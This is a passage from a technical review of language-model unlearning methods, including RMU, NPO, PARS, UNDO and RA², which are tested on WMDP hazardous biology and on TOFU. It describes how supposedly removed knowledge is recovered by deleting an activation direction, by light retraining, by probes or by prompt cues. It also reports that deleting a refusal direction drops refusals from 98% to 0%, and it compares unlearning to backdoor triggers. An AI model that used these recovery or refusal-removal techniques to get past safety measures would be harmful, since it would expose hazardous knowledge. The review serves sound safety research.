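For plain RMU, deleting the direction closed 57% of the gap, and training on mathematics closed 92%. The model could not have learned biology from the mathematics problems, so in this model most of what the deletion failed to restore was still in the weights. The same argument does not apply to RMU with ILU, where both repairs raised accuracy to only about 58%.

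Some of the other rows provide little evidence about a selective block. The NPO model wrote incoherent text whatever the prompt, so its recovered multiple-choice score may not reflect anything it could express. Gradient difference had lowered MMLU to 24.9%, about chance. Training on mathematics repaired the model as a whole, and its biology score rose with the rest. In both cases, the retain loss had failed to confine the damage to the forgotten topic.

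Multiple-choice accuracy also overstates the recovery in the RMU models. On questions whose answers the repair had corrected, the models' written reasoning supported the correct answer in only 40% of cases for plain RMU and 47% for RMU with ILU, compared with 63% and 60% on questions they had answered correctly all along. The samples were small, but they suggest that the models had little usable knowledge to support some of the regained answers.

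In RMU with ILU, the unlearning block is separate from the mechanism that makes the model refuse harmful requests. Earlier research had found that a single direction in the activations largely controls refusal. Deleting that direction lowered the model's refusal rate on harmful requests from 98% to 0% but did not raise its biology accuracy. The confidence interval ruled out a gain of more than 1.4 percentage points. A clean test was not possible in the other five models.

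### Growing opposition to the answer

The losses in gradient difference and NPO contain no target vector, so researchers have no obvious direction to look for. Yang and colleagues searched neuron by neuron instead. As a formula, their influence score for neuron $i$ at token $k$ is

$$A_{i,k}=h_{i,k}\,\frac{\partial \pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\partial h_{i,k}}$$

where $h_{i,k}$ is the neuron's activity and $y$ is the forgotten answer. The highest score across the tokens of a question measures how strongly the neuron supports the answer, and the lowest measures how strongly it opposes it. After unlearning, the main change was the growth in opposition from "spurious unlearning neurons".

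The score is biased against this finding. The derivative of a probability is proportional to the probability itself, so all the scores tend to shrink when the answer becomes less likely. This makes suppression look like removal, because it reduces the measured opposition as well as the support, yet the opposition still grew.

After unlearning with gradient difference, support fell only in the last layers of the Llama model. The new opposition appeared mainly in the query and key vectors of the attention layers. The match between one token's query and another token's key determines how much information passes between them, and the value vectors carry that information. A change to the queries and keys can therefore keep facts about a celebrity from reaching the position where the model writes its answer, without altering the facts.

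#### Penalising the opposition

If gradient difference hides answers by strengthening the opposition, preventing that growth should force training to reduce the support instead. Yang and colleagues tested this with SSIUU, the penalty that made their models more resistant to retraining. At training step $t$, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GradDiff}}+\lambda\sum_{i\in I^-}\big(A_i^{(t)}-A_i^{(t-1)}\big)^2$$

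Here $A_i$ is the same kind of score, calculated for single weights to save computation, and $I^-$ is the set of weights with negative scores. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The models remained easy to retrain when $\lambda$ was a tenth of the chosen value, and accuracy on unseen questions about other celebrities began to fall when it was ten times that value.

With the penalty, the loss of support spread across many parts of the network. The later layers favoured the correct answer over a random wrong one about half the time, as expected by chance, compared with about 20% after gradient difference alone. Both changes fit the account.

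The retraining scores are weaker evidence than they appear. The forget set had about 33 celebrity questions, and the researchers tested only those that the unlearned model had answered wrongly. Each question had three options, so a model that made new random guesses after retraining would get about 33% right. Gradient difference on Llama reached 48.1%, which suggests real recovery. The 14.8% with SSIUU is below the guessing rate, so it mainly shows that the model kept giving its earlier wrong answers. On a Qwen model of similar size, gradient difference reached only 27.8% even without the penalty.

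Yang and colleagues also ran the test on TOFU, where they scored written answers by word overlap and so avoided this problem. The original model scored 90.4 on the forget questions.

| Method | After unlearning | After retraining on a tenth of the forget set |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 19.3 | 45.4 |
| Gradient difference with SSIUU | 17.8 | 31.8 |
| RMU | 14.0 | 88.0 |
| Training toward a refusal | 19.6 | 87.4 |

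The penalty roughly halved the recovery after gradient difference. Retraining almost completely reversed RMU and refusal training, even though the retraining data contained none of the test questions. Retraining on ordinary instructions instead left gradient difference at about 21 on TOFU, with or without SSIUU.

### Lost connections to the words of the question

Weaker links between tokens should make the answer depend less on the relevant words in the question. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, propose that unlearning works in just this way. They did not look at attention weights. They deleted one token at a time from the prompt and measured the change in the answer's probability:

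$$C(x_i,y)=\mathrm{LP}(x,y)-\mathrm{LP}(x\setminus x_i,\,y)$$

$\mathrm{LP}$ is the average log-probability per token of the answer $y$, and $x\setminus x_i$ is the prompt without token $x_i$. The tokens with the largest positive values are the key words for that answer. The researchers identified the key words before and after unlearning and counted a model as keeping its focus if the two sets overlapped enough.

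The experiments tested six unlearning methods on BBC news, the Harry Potter novels and WMDP biology. On news questions, a model kept its focus in 69% of cases on average when it still answered correctly, and in 35% when it no longer did. The gap was smaller for the novels (50% against 28%) and smallest for WMDP (24% against 18%).

These figures do not show that the lost focus caused the wrong answer. The researchers calculated the key words for whichever answer the model gave. A model that gives a different answer will probably rely on different words, so the key words would change even if the damage were elsewhere. On WMDP, the models usually failed the overlap test even when they still answered correctly.

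In a second experiment, the researchers left the weights alone and added to the prompt a short sentence that drew attention to the original key words. This brought back about 50% of the lost answers on news, 31% on the novels and 54% on WMDP. The WMDP figure is probably inflated, because WMDP questions offer only four options and the researchers tried different combinations of key words, which would have given a guessing model several chances. Guessing is much less likely to produce the right answer to an open question about the news, so the news result shows that the model could still reach part of the knowledge without any change to its weights.

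The methods also differed in the news results. NPO with cross-entropy on the retain set lost the most focus, dropping from 81% to 24%, and regained 73% of its lost answers. RMU's focus fell only from 67% to 57%, and it regained just 10%. One would expect this pattern if NPO weakens the links between the question and the answer while RMU adds a large random vector to the residual stream, since pointing to the right words does not remove that vector.

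#### Blocking the opening of the answer

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) locates the damage in the answer's wording instead of in the question. TOFU answers usually begin with a stock phrase that repeats part of the question, then give the fact. In one of the paper's experiments, the prompt already contained this opening, so the model only had to supply the fact, such as an author's name. The unlearned model then gave the forgotten fact in about 90% of cases, more often than when it had to write the whole answer.

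The forget loss makes this outcome plausible. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the loss falls whether training makes the opening or the name less likely. Openings recur across many forget examples, so one change can lower the loss on all of them. But the retain questions use similar openings, so the model still has to detect the forgotten authors to block the phrase only for them. The weakened links between tokens may be one way it does this, and the two accounts are compatible.

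### Withholding in the last layer

Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues (2024), in *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not*, trained Llama 2 and Mistral models to withhold whatever knowledge the prompt named. For example, when asked where the Eiffel Tower is, the model had to reply "forgot" if the prompt marked "Paris" as forgotten, but answer as usual if it marked "Japan". The training combined a loss for each case, much like a forget loss and a retain loss, but it was not meant to remove the knowledge permanently.

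The researchers converted the activations at each layer into word probabilities. In the Eiffel Tower example, "Paris" was the most probable word near the end of the prompt, whichever word the prompt had marked. "Forgot" became the most probable word only in the final layer, at the last token. The researchers concluded that the models "pretend to forget".

They also measured how often the correct answer was the leading word in a layer. For Llama 2 with seven billion weights, after the training method that worked best, the score was 0.03 on questions like those in training and 0.14 on general knowledge, so the answer was rarely visible in this way. But the score was 0.00 when they trained only the last layer. That training could not have removed anything from earlier layers, so a low score does not show that the knowledge is absent.

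With only its last layer trained, Llama 2 replied "forgot" to 99% of the general-knowledge questions where it should have, but it answered only 5% of the questions it was supposed to answer. A block in the last layer was easy to learn, but making it selective required changes in earlier layers.

### Measuring how deep the change goes

Reading words out of the middle layers can miss knowledge that is stored in another form. Activation patching copies activations from one run into another to test whether a model can use that knowledge. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, use it to score unlearning on TOFU. They copy one layer's activations from the unlearned model into the original model, at the positions where the original model predicts the forgotten fact. If the original model can still predict the fact, the copied activations must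 have kept the information it needs.

For comparison, they do the same with a model that never learned the forget set. Let $\Delta_l^{\text{ret}}$ be the drop in the fact's log-probability after copying layer $l$ from this retrained model, and $\Delta_l^{\text{unl}}$ the drop after copying it from the unlearned one. The score is

$$\text{UDS}=\frac{\sum_l \Delta_l^{\text{ret}}\,\mathrm{clip}\big(\Delta_l^{\text{unl}}/\Delta_l^{\text{ret}},\,0,\,1\big)}{\sum_l \Delta_l^{\text{ret}}}$$

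over the layers where $\Delta_l^{\text{ret}}$ is above 0.05. A score of 0 means the knowledge is intact, and 1 means it is as absent as in the retrained model. If the retrained model's activations cost 2 nats at some layer and the unlearned model's cost 0.5, that layer counts as 25% erased.

On models whose training history is known, the score is close to the fraction of the forget set left out of training. Models trained without 10%, 50% or all of the forget set scored 0.15, 0.50 and 1.00, respectively. Of 20 measures, the score also best distinguished models that had trained on the forget set from models that had not.

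The score is less suitable for RMU, which leaves the model's later layers unchanged. Activations that contain RMU's large random vector should therefore disrupt the original model much as they disrupt the unlearned one. The drop would be large and the score close to 1, even though deleting the vector brings much of the knowledge back. The score measures whether the original model can use the activations as they are, not whether they still contain the knowledge.

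If the model that receives the activations has already learned the fact, its later layers may complete the answer themselves. *TULIP* (2026) avoids this by copying activations into a model that never learned the fact. Past a certain layer, that model reads out the answer as well as one that did learn it. Early layers therefore form the fact, and later layers can read it out without having learned it. The boundary between the two varies widely from one forgotten token to another, so a method that always edits the same layers will sometimes miss the ones that form the fact.

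Earlier work that Lee, Kim and Jo summarise found that fine-tuning mostly alters the model's last layers, where it changes how strongly neurons fire but barely changes the vectors they add to the residual stream. RMU instead changes the output vectors of neurons in early layers, without changing what makes those neurons fire.

### Training against probes

If the knowledge remains in the hidden layers, the forget loss could apply there too. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, begin with a geometric argument for why an output loss may not reach it. The last step of a language model multiplies the hidden vector by a matrix $W$ to get one score per word in the vocabulary. For a unit direction $v$ in the hidden space, define

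$$\Delta(v)=\min_{\lambda}\,\|Wv-\lambda\mathbf{1}\|_\infty$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. If $\Delta(v)$ is zero, moving the hidden vector along $v$ adds the same amount to every word's score, and the word probabilities stay the same. Information along $v$ is then invisible in the output.

The researchers then derive one bound for the information in the output and another for the information in the hidden vector. The bounds are hard to compare because the first treats the prompt as known and the second does not. Once the prompt is known, the hidden vector is fixed, so it carries no further information either. The geometric argument holds without the bounds, but it shows only that a model could hide knowledge this way.

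To test whether unlearned models still hold the forgotten answers in their hidden layers, the researchers trained a new output matrix for each layer on 80% of the forget questions and tested it on the remaining 20%. These matrices act as probes that write whole answers, unlike linear probes, which only choose between labels. When asked in which year Elton John's stag party took place, a model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, but a probe at layer 28 gave the correct year, 2005. For most of the models tested on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, the probes recovered more of the forgotten material from hidden layers than appeared in the model's output. RMU had seemed effective when tested with linear probes on WMDP, but the new probes recovered a large amount of the forgotten material.

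Part of a probe's score may come from its own training, which includes correct answers about the same authors or articles. Applying the same probes to a model that was never trained on the forget set would measure that part.

PARS, the method they built on these probes, adds the probes' loss to the objective:

$$\min_\theta\;\Big[\mathcal{L}_f(\theta)+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_r(\theta)-\frac{\beta}{|L_p|}\,\mathcal{L}_p\big(\theta,\phi^*(\theta)\big)\Big]$$

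Here $\mathcal{L}_f$ is the NPO loss, $\mathcal{L}_r$ is cross-entropy on the retain set, and $L_p$ is a set of four hidden layers. $\phi^*(\theta)$ are the best probes for the current model, and $\mathcal{L}_p$ is their loss on the forget set. Because of the minus sign, training rewards the model for making even the best probes fail. An ordinary gate late in the network would no longer be enough to lower the total loss fully, since the probes read the layers before it.

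| | NPO | PARS |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU: forgotten answers still correct | 18.6 | 13.0 |
| TOFU: the same after retraining | 20.4 | 20.4 |
| TOFU: at least one correct answer in 64 attempts | 75.9 | 73.7 |
| News: overlap when continuing forgotten articles, after retraining | 41.5 | 26.8 |
| News: overlap on questions about forgotten articles, after retraining | 50.1 | 45.3 |

PARS clearly helped on news, especially in preventing verbatim text from returning, and accuracy on retained news questions stayed about the same. On TOFU, its advantage disappeared after retraining, and 64 random attempts still produced the forgotten answer most of the time. The scores in Reisizadeh and colleagues' table imply that PARS cut recovery on news by 35% and 10% compared with SAM, another method designed to resist retraining, although the researchers claim reductions of 61% and 19%.

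These results are consistent with partial removal, but the knowledge could also have moved to a form or layer that the four probes do not detect. PARS added about two hours to training runs that otherwise took one or two hours.

### Copying only the visible behaviour

Another way to get past the block is to train a new model instead of reusing the old weights. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first tested whether a model loses its knowledge of a topic when its outputs match those of a model that never learned it. They trained one model with 100 million weights on English and Korean, and another of the same size on English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its word probabilities in both languages almost exactly matched those of the English-only model, and trained a third model from random weights to match the same probabilities.

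All three models now behaved almost identically, and none could write Korean. When the researchers trained them on Korean text, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the English-only model and the model that had started from random weights, which were about equally slow. The same thing happened with models that had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. No forget loss can set a better target than these outputs, so the remaining ability must come from the weights the bilingual model started with.

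The training method, distillation, explains the difference. A student model learns to reproduce a teacher's word probabilities by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{student}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

This loss uses only the teacher's outputs. If a block has made those outputs uninformative on Korean text, a student with random weights has no source from which to learn Korean, whatever the teacher's hidden layers still contain. In the hotel, a trainee who learns the job only by listening to the receptionist's calls never hears the famous guest's room number, even though the receptionist remembers it.

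Lee, Foote and colleagues next used unlearned models as teachers, with three different forget losses. In every case the student relearned the forgotten ability more slowly than its teacher, but the amount of protection depends on how well the teacher's output is blocked. In arithmetic, the weakest result came from RMU, whose teacher still got 6.8% of the forgotten problems right and only 62% of the retained ones. The best teacher, trained toward equal probabilities for all words on forget data, scored 1.3% and 80%.

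Training a student from scratch is expensive. UNDO, short for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs, therefore starts from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

$$\theta_{\text{student}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N$$

$N$ is a set of random weights, $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to replace, and $\beta$ scales the noise. With $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.1$, each weight keeps 40% of its old value and gains a little noise. Distillation then repairs the abilities that show in the teacher's outputs, but it doesn't train the student to repair abilities that those outputs don't show.

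A larger $\alpha$ made the forgotten ability harder to relearn but required more distillation. At the strongest settings, UNDO resisted retraining about as well as a model trained from scratch without the forgotten data, while using 60% to 80% as much computation. The amount of noise mattered much less than $\alpha$, and shrinking the weights also worked. The resistance apparently comes from damaging the old weights broadly and then repairing only the abilities the model still displays.

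The gains were smaller on WMDP, where the researchers used a two-billion-parameter Gemma model and $\alpha=0.25$. UNDO slowed relearning of hazardous biology and computer security, but MMLU fell by 4.88% on average, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee, Foote and colleagues suspect that they distilled too little. They used text amounting to 0.015% of Gemma's original training data, compared with 20% to 35% in the language and arithmetic experiments. The student may not have trained enough to recover the general knowledge that the damage had disturbed.

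## Harmless questions that set off the block

A gate should also act on harmless questions that contain its cue. If words such as "virus" and "pathogen" bring $g(x)$ close to 1, the model should fail on a question about plants or accounting that mentions them, even though it answers the same question correctly without them. A model that had lost its knowledge of dangerous viruses should still answer correctly in both cases, because the answer doesn't depend on that knowledge.

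A cue elsewhere in the prompt can set off the block even when the question is harmless. If RMU adds its vector at a word near the start of the prompt, attention can carry the effect to the answer. The neurons that detect the topic may also still be active at the answer.

### Tests that a classifier can pass

Ordinary benchmarks rarely include harmless questions that set off the block. In *Position*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) surveyed 72 papers from 2024 on language model unlearning and found that 82% tested forgetting and retention on separate sets of questions. They argue that this rewards algorithms that merely classify each question as one to forget or one to keep.

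On TOFU, the classifier can be very simple. Thaker and colleagues wrote a filter that replaces the answer with a refusal if the full name of a forgotten author appears in the question or the answer. It blocked every forget question in the two smaller tasks and 99.7% in the largest, and it let every retain question through. It missed only one example, which gave just the author's last name.

ECO corrupts the prompt when a separate classifier detects the forgotten topic. In an early version, the classifier relied on the subject name, which the standard test software puts in the first line of each prompt, rather than on hazardous knowledge. The retain questions came from subjects such as "college biology", while no WMDP subject name included the word "college". The classifier separated the two sets perfectly with that line, but its accuracy fell to 37%, worse than guessing, without it.

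Thaker and colleagues then put two TOFU questions in one prompt. The first was about the name of an author born in Astana (Nikolai Abilov, whom the model should forget), and the second was about one born in Accra (Adwoa Ampomah, whom it should keep). A model retrained without data on the forgotten authors made up an answer to the first question and got the second right. A model trained to prefer refusals replied only that it wasn't sure it could help. ECO gave both names, so its classifier had failed to detect the forgotten author.

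Models trained with either method answered retain questions well when asked them alone, but much worse on paired prompts. Answer quality changed less with gradient ascent, although it was lower to begin with.

### Two questions in one prompt

Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) extended the paired prompts to four datasets in a benchmark called BLUR. They scored from 0 to 1 how much of the original model's answer to a retain question reappeared in the unlearned model's answer.

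| Dataset | Method | Retain question alone | With a forget question before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | Gradient ascent | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| Harry Potter | NPO with KL | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| WMDP | Gradient ascent with KL | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| Famous people | NPO with KL | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| TOFU | Gradient ascent | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| TOFU | Gradient ascent with KL | 0.59 | 0.38 |

These drops probably overstate the false alarms. In Hu and colleagues' example, the original model explained Euler's theorem one way when asked about it alone and another way when a question about norovirus came first. Its own score on paired prompts would therefore also be well below 1, but Hu and colleagues don't report that score.

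On TOFU, the forget question lowered scores much more for the model trained with a retain loss than for the one trained without it. This would be expected if the retain loss makes the block selective, because gradient ascent alone damages both kinds of answer and leaves less for a cue to block. But on the other three datasets, scores fell by similar proportions with and without the KL loss.

Hu and colleagues also wrote 50 questions that can't be split into two parts, such as how the One Ring and the Elder Wand show the corrupting influence of power. The models had unlearned Harry Potter but not *The Lord of the Rings*. A language model graded what they wrote about *The Lord of the Rings* from 1 to 5, and more than 80% of the answers scored below 3. A good answer is harder to define for these questions, and the original model also made mistakes, such as claiming that the One Ring was not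 a physical object.

Jeung, Yoon and No (2025), in *SEPS*, put both orders of a TOFU pair into one score:

$$\text{SEPS}=\max(\text{RIS}-\text{FIS},\,0)$$

RIS is the average quality of the answers to retain questions in mixed prompts, and FIS is the same average for forget questions. A perfect model would score 1. Jeung and colleagues tested ten methods on TOFU's three tasks, and 23 of the 30 scores were below 0.1. One method trains the model toward maximum uncertainty on forget questions. In the smallest task, it scored 0.72 for retention and 0.97 for forgetting on separate questions, but 0.04 on mixed prompts.

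A score near zero can reflect a false alarm, where the model answers neither question well, as happened with the maximum-uncertainty model. It can also reflect a miss, where the model answers both, as gradient difference tended to do. Readers need the two averages behind the score to tell these cases apart.

When a prompt contained two questions about retained authors, models trained to reply "I don't know" often failed on the second. They did worse on it than on a single question about a forgotten author. The likely cause is the unfamiliar format, since these models had trained only on single questions. A test that pairs questions in one prompt therefore needs a control prompt with two questions about retained authors.

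Jeung and colleagues' remedy is to train on prompts that mix forget and retain questions in both orders, so that the model has retained answers to preserve even when a forget question is present. Their version with "I don't know" answers scored 0.55 on the smallest task. The version that trains toward maximum uncertainty scored 0.18 and still did poorly when the forget question came first. Both distinguished forget questions from retain questions better than the other methods in prompts with up to eight questions.

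### One word as a trigger

A full forget question is a strong cue, and a developer may not mind if a model stops cooperating after someone asks about biological weapons. Thaker and colleagues therefore also tested a much smaller change, replacing one wrong option in MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in the WMDP forget set. They left out questions where it could be the right answer, such as those asking which option does not apply. The original model generally did better on the changed questions, presumably because the new option was easy to rule out. After RMU, accuracy fell by 28% across MMLU, to near the level of guessing.

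Dang and colleagues explain this by comparing unlearning to a backdoor attack, where someone adds poisoned examples to the training data so that the model behaves normally until a trigger appears in the input. In their comparison, the forget set is the poisoned data, its words are the triggers, and the random vector in RMU is the behaviour they set off. The retain loss corresponds to the defence, because it trains the model to behave normally elsewhere. The comparison doesn't imply that anyone intends the false alarms.

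They ran the "SARS-CoV-2" test on nine versions of Zephyr-7B. Compared with the original model, accuracy on the changed questions was on average 23.3% lower, in relative terms, for three methods that redirect activations and 43.3% lower for six based on preference training. The table gives the accuracies for some of the models, and its last column shows models trained with the fix Dang and colleagues propose. DPO here trains the model to prefer "I don't know" to the forgotten answer.

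| Method | WMDP | MMLU | MMLU with the inserted word | The same, trained with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.4 | 58.4 | 59.8 | – |
| RMU | 28.2 | 56.8 | 47.3 | 52.3 |
| Adaptive RMU | 28.6 | 56.7 | 43.3 | 56.6 |
| NPO with KL | 27.2 | 55.8 | 29.4 | 48.0 |
| NPO with squared error | 26.2 | 56.2 | 43.2 | 46.3 |
| DPO with squared error | 25.9 | 53.5 | 24.9 | 56.0 |

The ordinary MMLU scores barely show the problem. NPO with KL lost fewer than three points on the original questions but about 30 on the changed ones. The two families' results also overlap, since NPO with a squared-error retain loss did as well as Adaptive RMU, a variant that scales its target vector to the length of the original activation.

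Dang and colleagues also varied $c$, the constant in RMU's loss that sets the length of its target vector. Accuracy on the changed questions tended to fall as the vector got longer. This is consistent with a gate that adds the vector wherever it detects the cue, because a longer vector would do more damage each time a harmless question triggers the gate.

#### Adding noise to the retain targets

The fix, Random Noise Augmentation, changes only the retain loss. Each time the frozen original model processes a retain example, Dang and colleagues add a small random vector $\delta$ to its activations at one layer. The model being trained must then match the noisy activations or the outputs computed from them. This raised accuracy on the changed questions for all nine methods and had little effect on MMLU and WMDP scores.

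It is not obvious why the noise helps. Dang and colleagues prove that the probability of a noise-trained model resisting the effect of a forget word is approximately

$$\frac12-\frac1\pi\arctan\left[\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{\nu}}\left(1+\frac{\|g_{\text{per}}\|}{\|g\|}\right)^{-1}\right]$$

Here $\eta$ is the variance of the disturbance from the forget word, and $\nu$ is the variance of the added noise. The gradients $g_{\text{per}}$ and $g$ measure how sensitive the loss is to the activations with and without the forget word. Adding more noise raises the probability, but never above one half. The probability is about 35% when the two variances are equal and the two gradients are equal. The proof also assumes that a forget word disturbs the activations by small random amounts centred on zero, which is hard to reconcile with a trigger that adds a long vector in a fixed direction.

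For RMU, the noise doesn't even change the average objective. If the activations have $d$ components, then

$$\mathbb{E}_\delta\big\|z_\theta-(z_{\text{ref}}+\delta)\big\|^2=\|z_\theta-z_{\text{ref}}\|^2+d\nu$$

The last term is a constant, so a perfect gate still minimises the loss. Any benefit must come from how random variation in the training steps affects which solution the model reaches.

Dang and colleagues write that their method "blurs the decision boundary around forget-tokens", so that a single forget word is less likely to set off the block. They don't claim that it removes knowledge, and when they retrained the models on forget examples, the noise-trained ones recovered the hazardous knowledge faster than the others. Blocking fewer harmless questions is therefore no evidence of deeper forgetting. Another example is one of their comparison models, NPO with dropout, a common form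 of regularisation. It scored 58.7% on the changed questions, but it had hardly forgotten anything, since it also scored 51.9% on WMDP.

### Conflicting results on inserted words

Hu and colleagues ran a similar test and found the opposite ranking. After they inserted forget words into MMLU options, accuracy fell from 61.0% to 49.7% for RMU, but rose from 57.8% to 58.5% for gradient ascent and from 57.6% to 59.5% for NPO with KL. They suggest that gradient ascent and NPO make the forget words improbable, so options containing them are easier to reject.

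That explanation would apply equally to the NPO models of Dang and colleagues, whose accuracy collapsed. The small gains may have a simpler cause, since the original model also improved on the changed questions.

Both experiments used Zephyr-7B and the WMDP biology and security texts, and both changed one option per question. Both included NPO with a KL retain loss, so the presence of a retain loss can't explain the difference. Dang and colleagues always inserted "SARS-CoV-2", while Hu and colleagues drew at random from a long list of technical terms, such as "Mpro", a viral enzyme. Rare terms may be weaker cues for NPO, although they were strong enough to disrupt RMU.

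The strength and form of the forgetting may matter more. Hu and colleagues converted the WMDP questions to open questions and measured forgetting in the written answers. Their gradient ascent and NPO models wrote badly but still did well on multiple-choice questions, which may rarely have set off the block. Multiple-choice questions clearly did set it off in Dang and colleagues' models, whose accuracy on WMDP's multiple-choice questions had fallen to near chance.

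Results for RMU also vary, even with the same word and the same base model. Accuracy fell to near chance in Thaker and colleagues' test and to 47.3% in Dang and colleagues' test. In *RA²* (Ling, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), it averaged 52.6% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. Random variation between runs is too small to explain the gap, and training settings such as the length of the target vector are a more likely cause. Neither ranking of the methods is reliable until someone runs both word lists on the same models, trained to the same WMDP accuracy.

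### Moving activations toward retained text

If RMU's vector causes the damage, a different target might make false alarms less harmful. Ling and colleagues' method, Retain-Anchored Attraction or RA², moves forget activations toward those that ordinary text produces. The later layers then receive input they can process, even when a harmless question triggers the block.

The method first runs retain text through the model and collects activations at one layer (the seventh, for Zephyr). From these it selects 5,000 that lie far apart, called anchors, and keeps updating them during training. For each forget token, it finds the three anchors closest in direction to the token's activation $u$ and pulls the activation toward them:

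$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda_f\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\Big[\sum_{j}a_j\big(1-\cos(u,r_j)\big)\Big]+\lambda_r\,\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\big\|h_\theta-h_{\text{ref}}\big\|^2$$

Here $r_j$ are the nearby anchors. The weights $a_j$ add up to 1 and are largest for the closest anchor. The second term is the same kind of retain loss as in RMU, applied one layer higher.

On ordinary MMLU questions, Zephyr scored 56.4% after RMU and 56.6% after RA². Ling and colleagues then placed a WMDP question and its answer before each MMLU question. Accuracy fell to 29.4% with RMU, close to random guessing, and to 43.0% with RA². Over ten runs, accuracy on these prompts averaged 29.5% with RMU and 42.2% with RA², compared with 55.9% for the original model, which the longer prompt hardly affected.

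A milder context can also set off the block. When asked which pigment makes plants green, the RMU model answered "chlorophyll". When the researchers added a note saying that the prompt came from a biosecurity review and that nobody wanted operational instructions, the RMU model wrote "This is a saaaa", while the RA² model still answered "chlorophyll". With the same note before a question about which blood cells carry oxygen, the RMU model began a garbled sentence about people involved in accidents in 2019. The RA² model correctly answered red blood cells but repeated some syllables.

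To test whether it matters where the activations end up, Ling and colleagues reversed the sign of the pull, so that training pushed forget activations away from the anchors. Accuracy barely changed on the usual forget and retain tests, which were the WMDP biology questions (29.5% against 29.3%) and ordinary MMLU questions (57.1% against 56.6%). But when a hazardous question came before the MMLU question, accuracy dropped from 43.0% with the original pull to 24.0% with the reversed one. The reversed model was far more prone to false alarms, which the usual tests didn't show.

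RA² seems to reduce the harm from each false alarm, $c$, more than the rate of false alarms, $r$. Its forget loss still redirects activations on hazardous text, and the remaining drop of almost 14 points suggests that this redirection still disturbs harmless answers. The protection depends on the retain loss. Cutting the weight of that loss from 260 to 80 lowered accuracy after a hazardous question to 29.3%, no better than RMU. On the Harry Potter part of MUSE, RA² preserved retained knowledge about as well as the RMU methods, scoring 55.4 against 53.2 for RMU and 56.8 for RMU-LAT, a variant with adversarial training.

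### When the prompt contains the answer

The block can also act when the prompt supplies the forgotten fact. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* tested this on TOFU with two models that had unlearned 5% of the authors. Another language model graded the answers from 0 to 1.

| Model and method | No passage | With the passage | With the passage, after adding the context loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, RMU | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
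| Gemma 2B, NPO | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 8B, RMU | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3 8B, NPO | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.95 |

After RMU, the passage barely helped the model answer. In one example, the passage stated that the author Hina Ameen grew up in Karachi, and the RMU model replied with strings of "sb". The NPO model wrote fluently that she grew up in Tokyo. RMU scored about as well as NPO on other questions, so the models had not lost their general ability to answer questions.

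The added context loss is a KL term that keeps the model's answers close to the original model's when the prompt includes the passage, which makes these prompts a kind of retain example that contains the cue. With it, the RMU models still scored only 0.01 without the passage. They also handled reworded passages and names split across several sentences, so they were not just copying a fixed string. The loss weakened forgetting slightly more with NPO, raising scores without the passage by 0.06 on both models. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* notes that this trade-off may be unacceptable where removal has to be strict.

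### False alarms or damage near the topic

Even without a gate, unlearning may also damage knowledge close to the forgotten topic. A model that has lost some of its virology knowledge would do badly on a harmless virology question, whatever the wording. RMU cut Zephyr's accuracy on MMLU's virology questions from 52.4% to 25.9%, according to the WMDP results that Thaker and colleagues reproduce. Those questions contain likely cues for a gate and also rely on related knowledge, so either a gate or lost knowledge could explain the drop.

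Adding a cue to an unrelated question distinguishes blocked output from lost knowledge. If a model can name chlorophyll until the prompt mentions biosecurity, it hasn't lost the fact. Ling and colleagues built a more controlled version of this test from pairs of prompts with the same MMLU question. One prompt begins with the label "general biology" and the other with "biosecurity risk". For each label, they measured how far the unlearned model's scores for the four options had moved from the original model's. They then subtracted the "general biology" distance from the "biosecurity risk" distance. The table gives averages for Zephyr over ten runs.

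| Method | MMLU | Accuracy with the "biosecurity risk" label | Extra movement with that label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.1 | 53.1 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent | 27.0 | 20.8 | 0.07 |
| Gradient difference | 50.8 | 41.1 | 0.63 |
| RMU | 56.5 | 50.2 | 1.44 |
| RMU-LAT | 57.5 | 42.3 | 2.54 |
| RA² | 56.6 | 56.7 | 0.60 |

Gradient ascent damaged the model about equally under both labels, which is consistent with general damage. RMU and RMU-LAT left ordinary MMLU scores almost intact but responded much more strongly to the biosecurity label, which suggests that the label acts as a cue. Gradient difference shows signs of both general damage and a response to the cue. The movement scores depend on how widely each model spreads its option scores, so small differences between methods mean little. The label also caused RMU to lose few correct answers, since its accuracy was only about three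 points below the original model's.

General damage is clearest in the written answers Hu and colleagues collected when they asked their WMDP models about subjects such as astronomy and sociology. They used the original model to measure each answer's perplexity, or how improbable it was. Perplexity was 1.4 for the original model's own answers, 69 after gradient ascent with KL and 447 after NPO with KL. The prompts contained no forget question, and many of the subjects were far from biological weapons, so a cue probably didn't cause the damage. When one of these models fails on a paired prompt, only the drop beyond this general damage can count as a false alarm.

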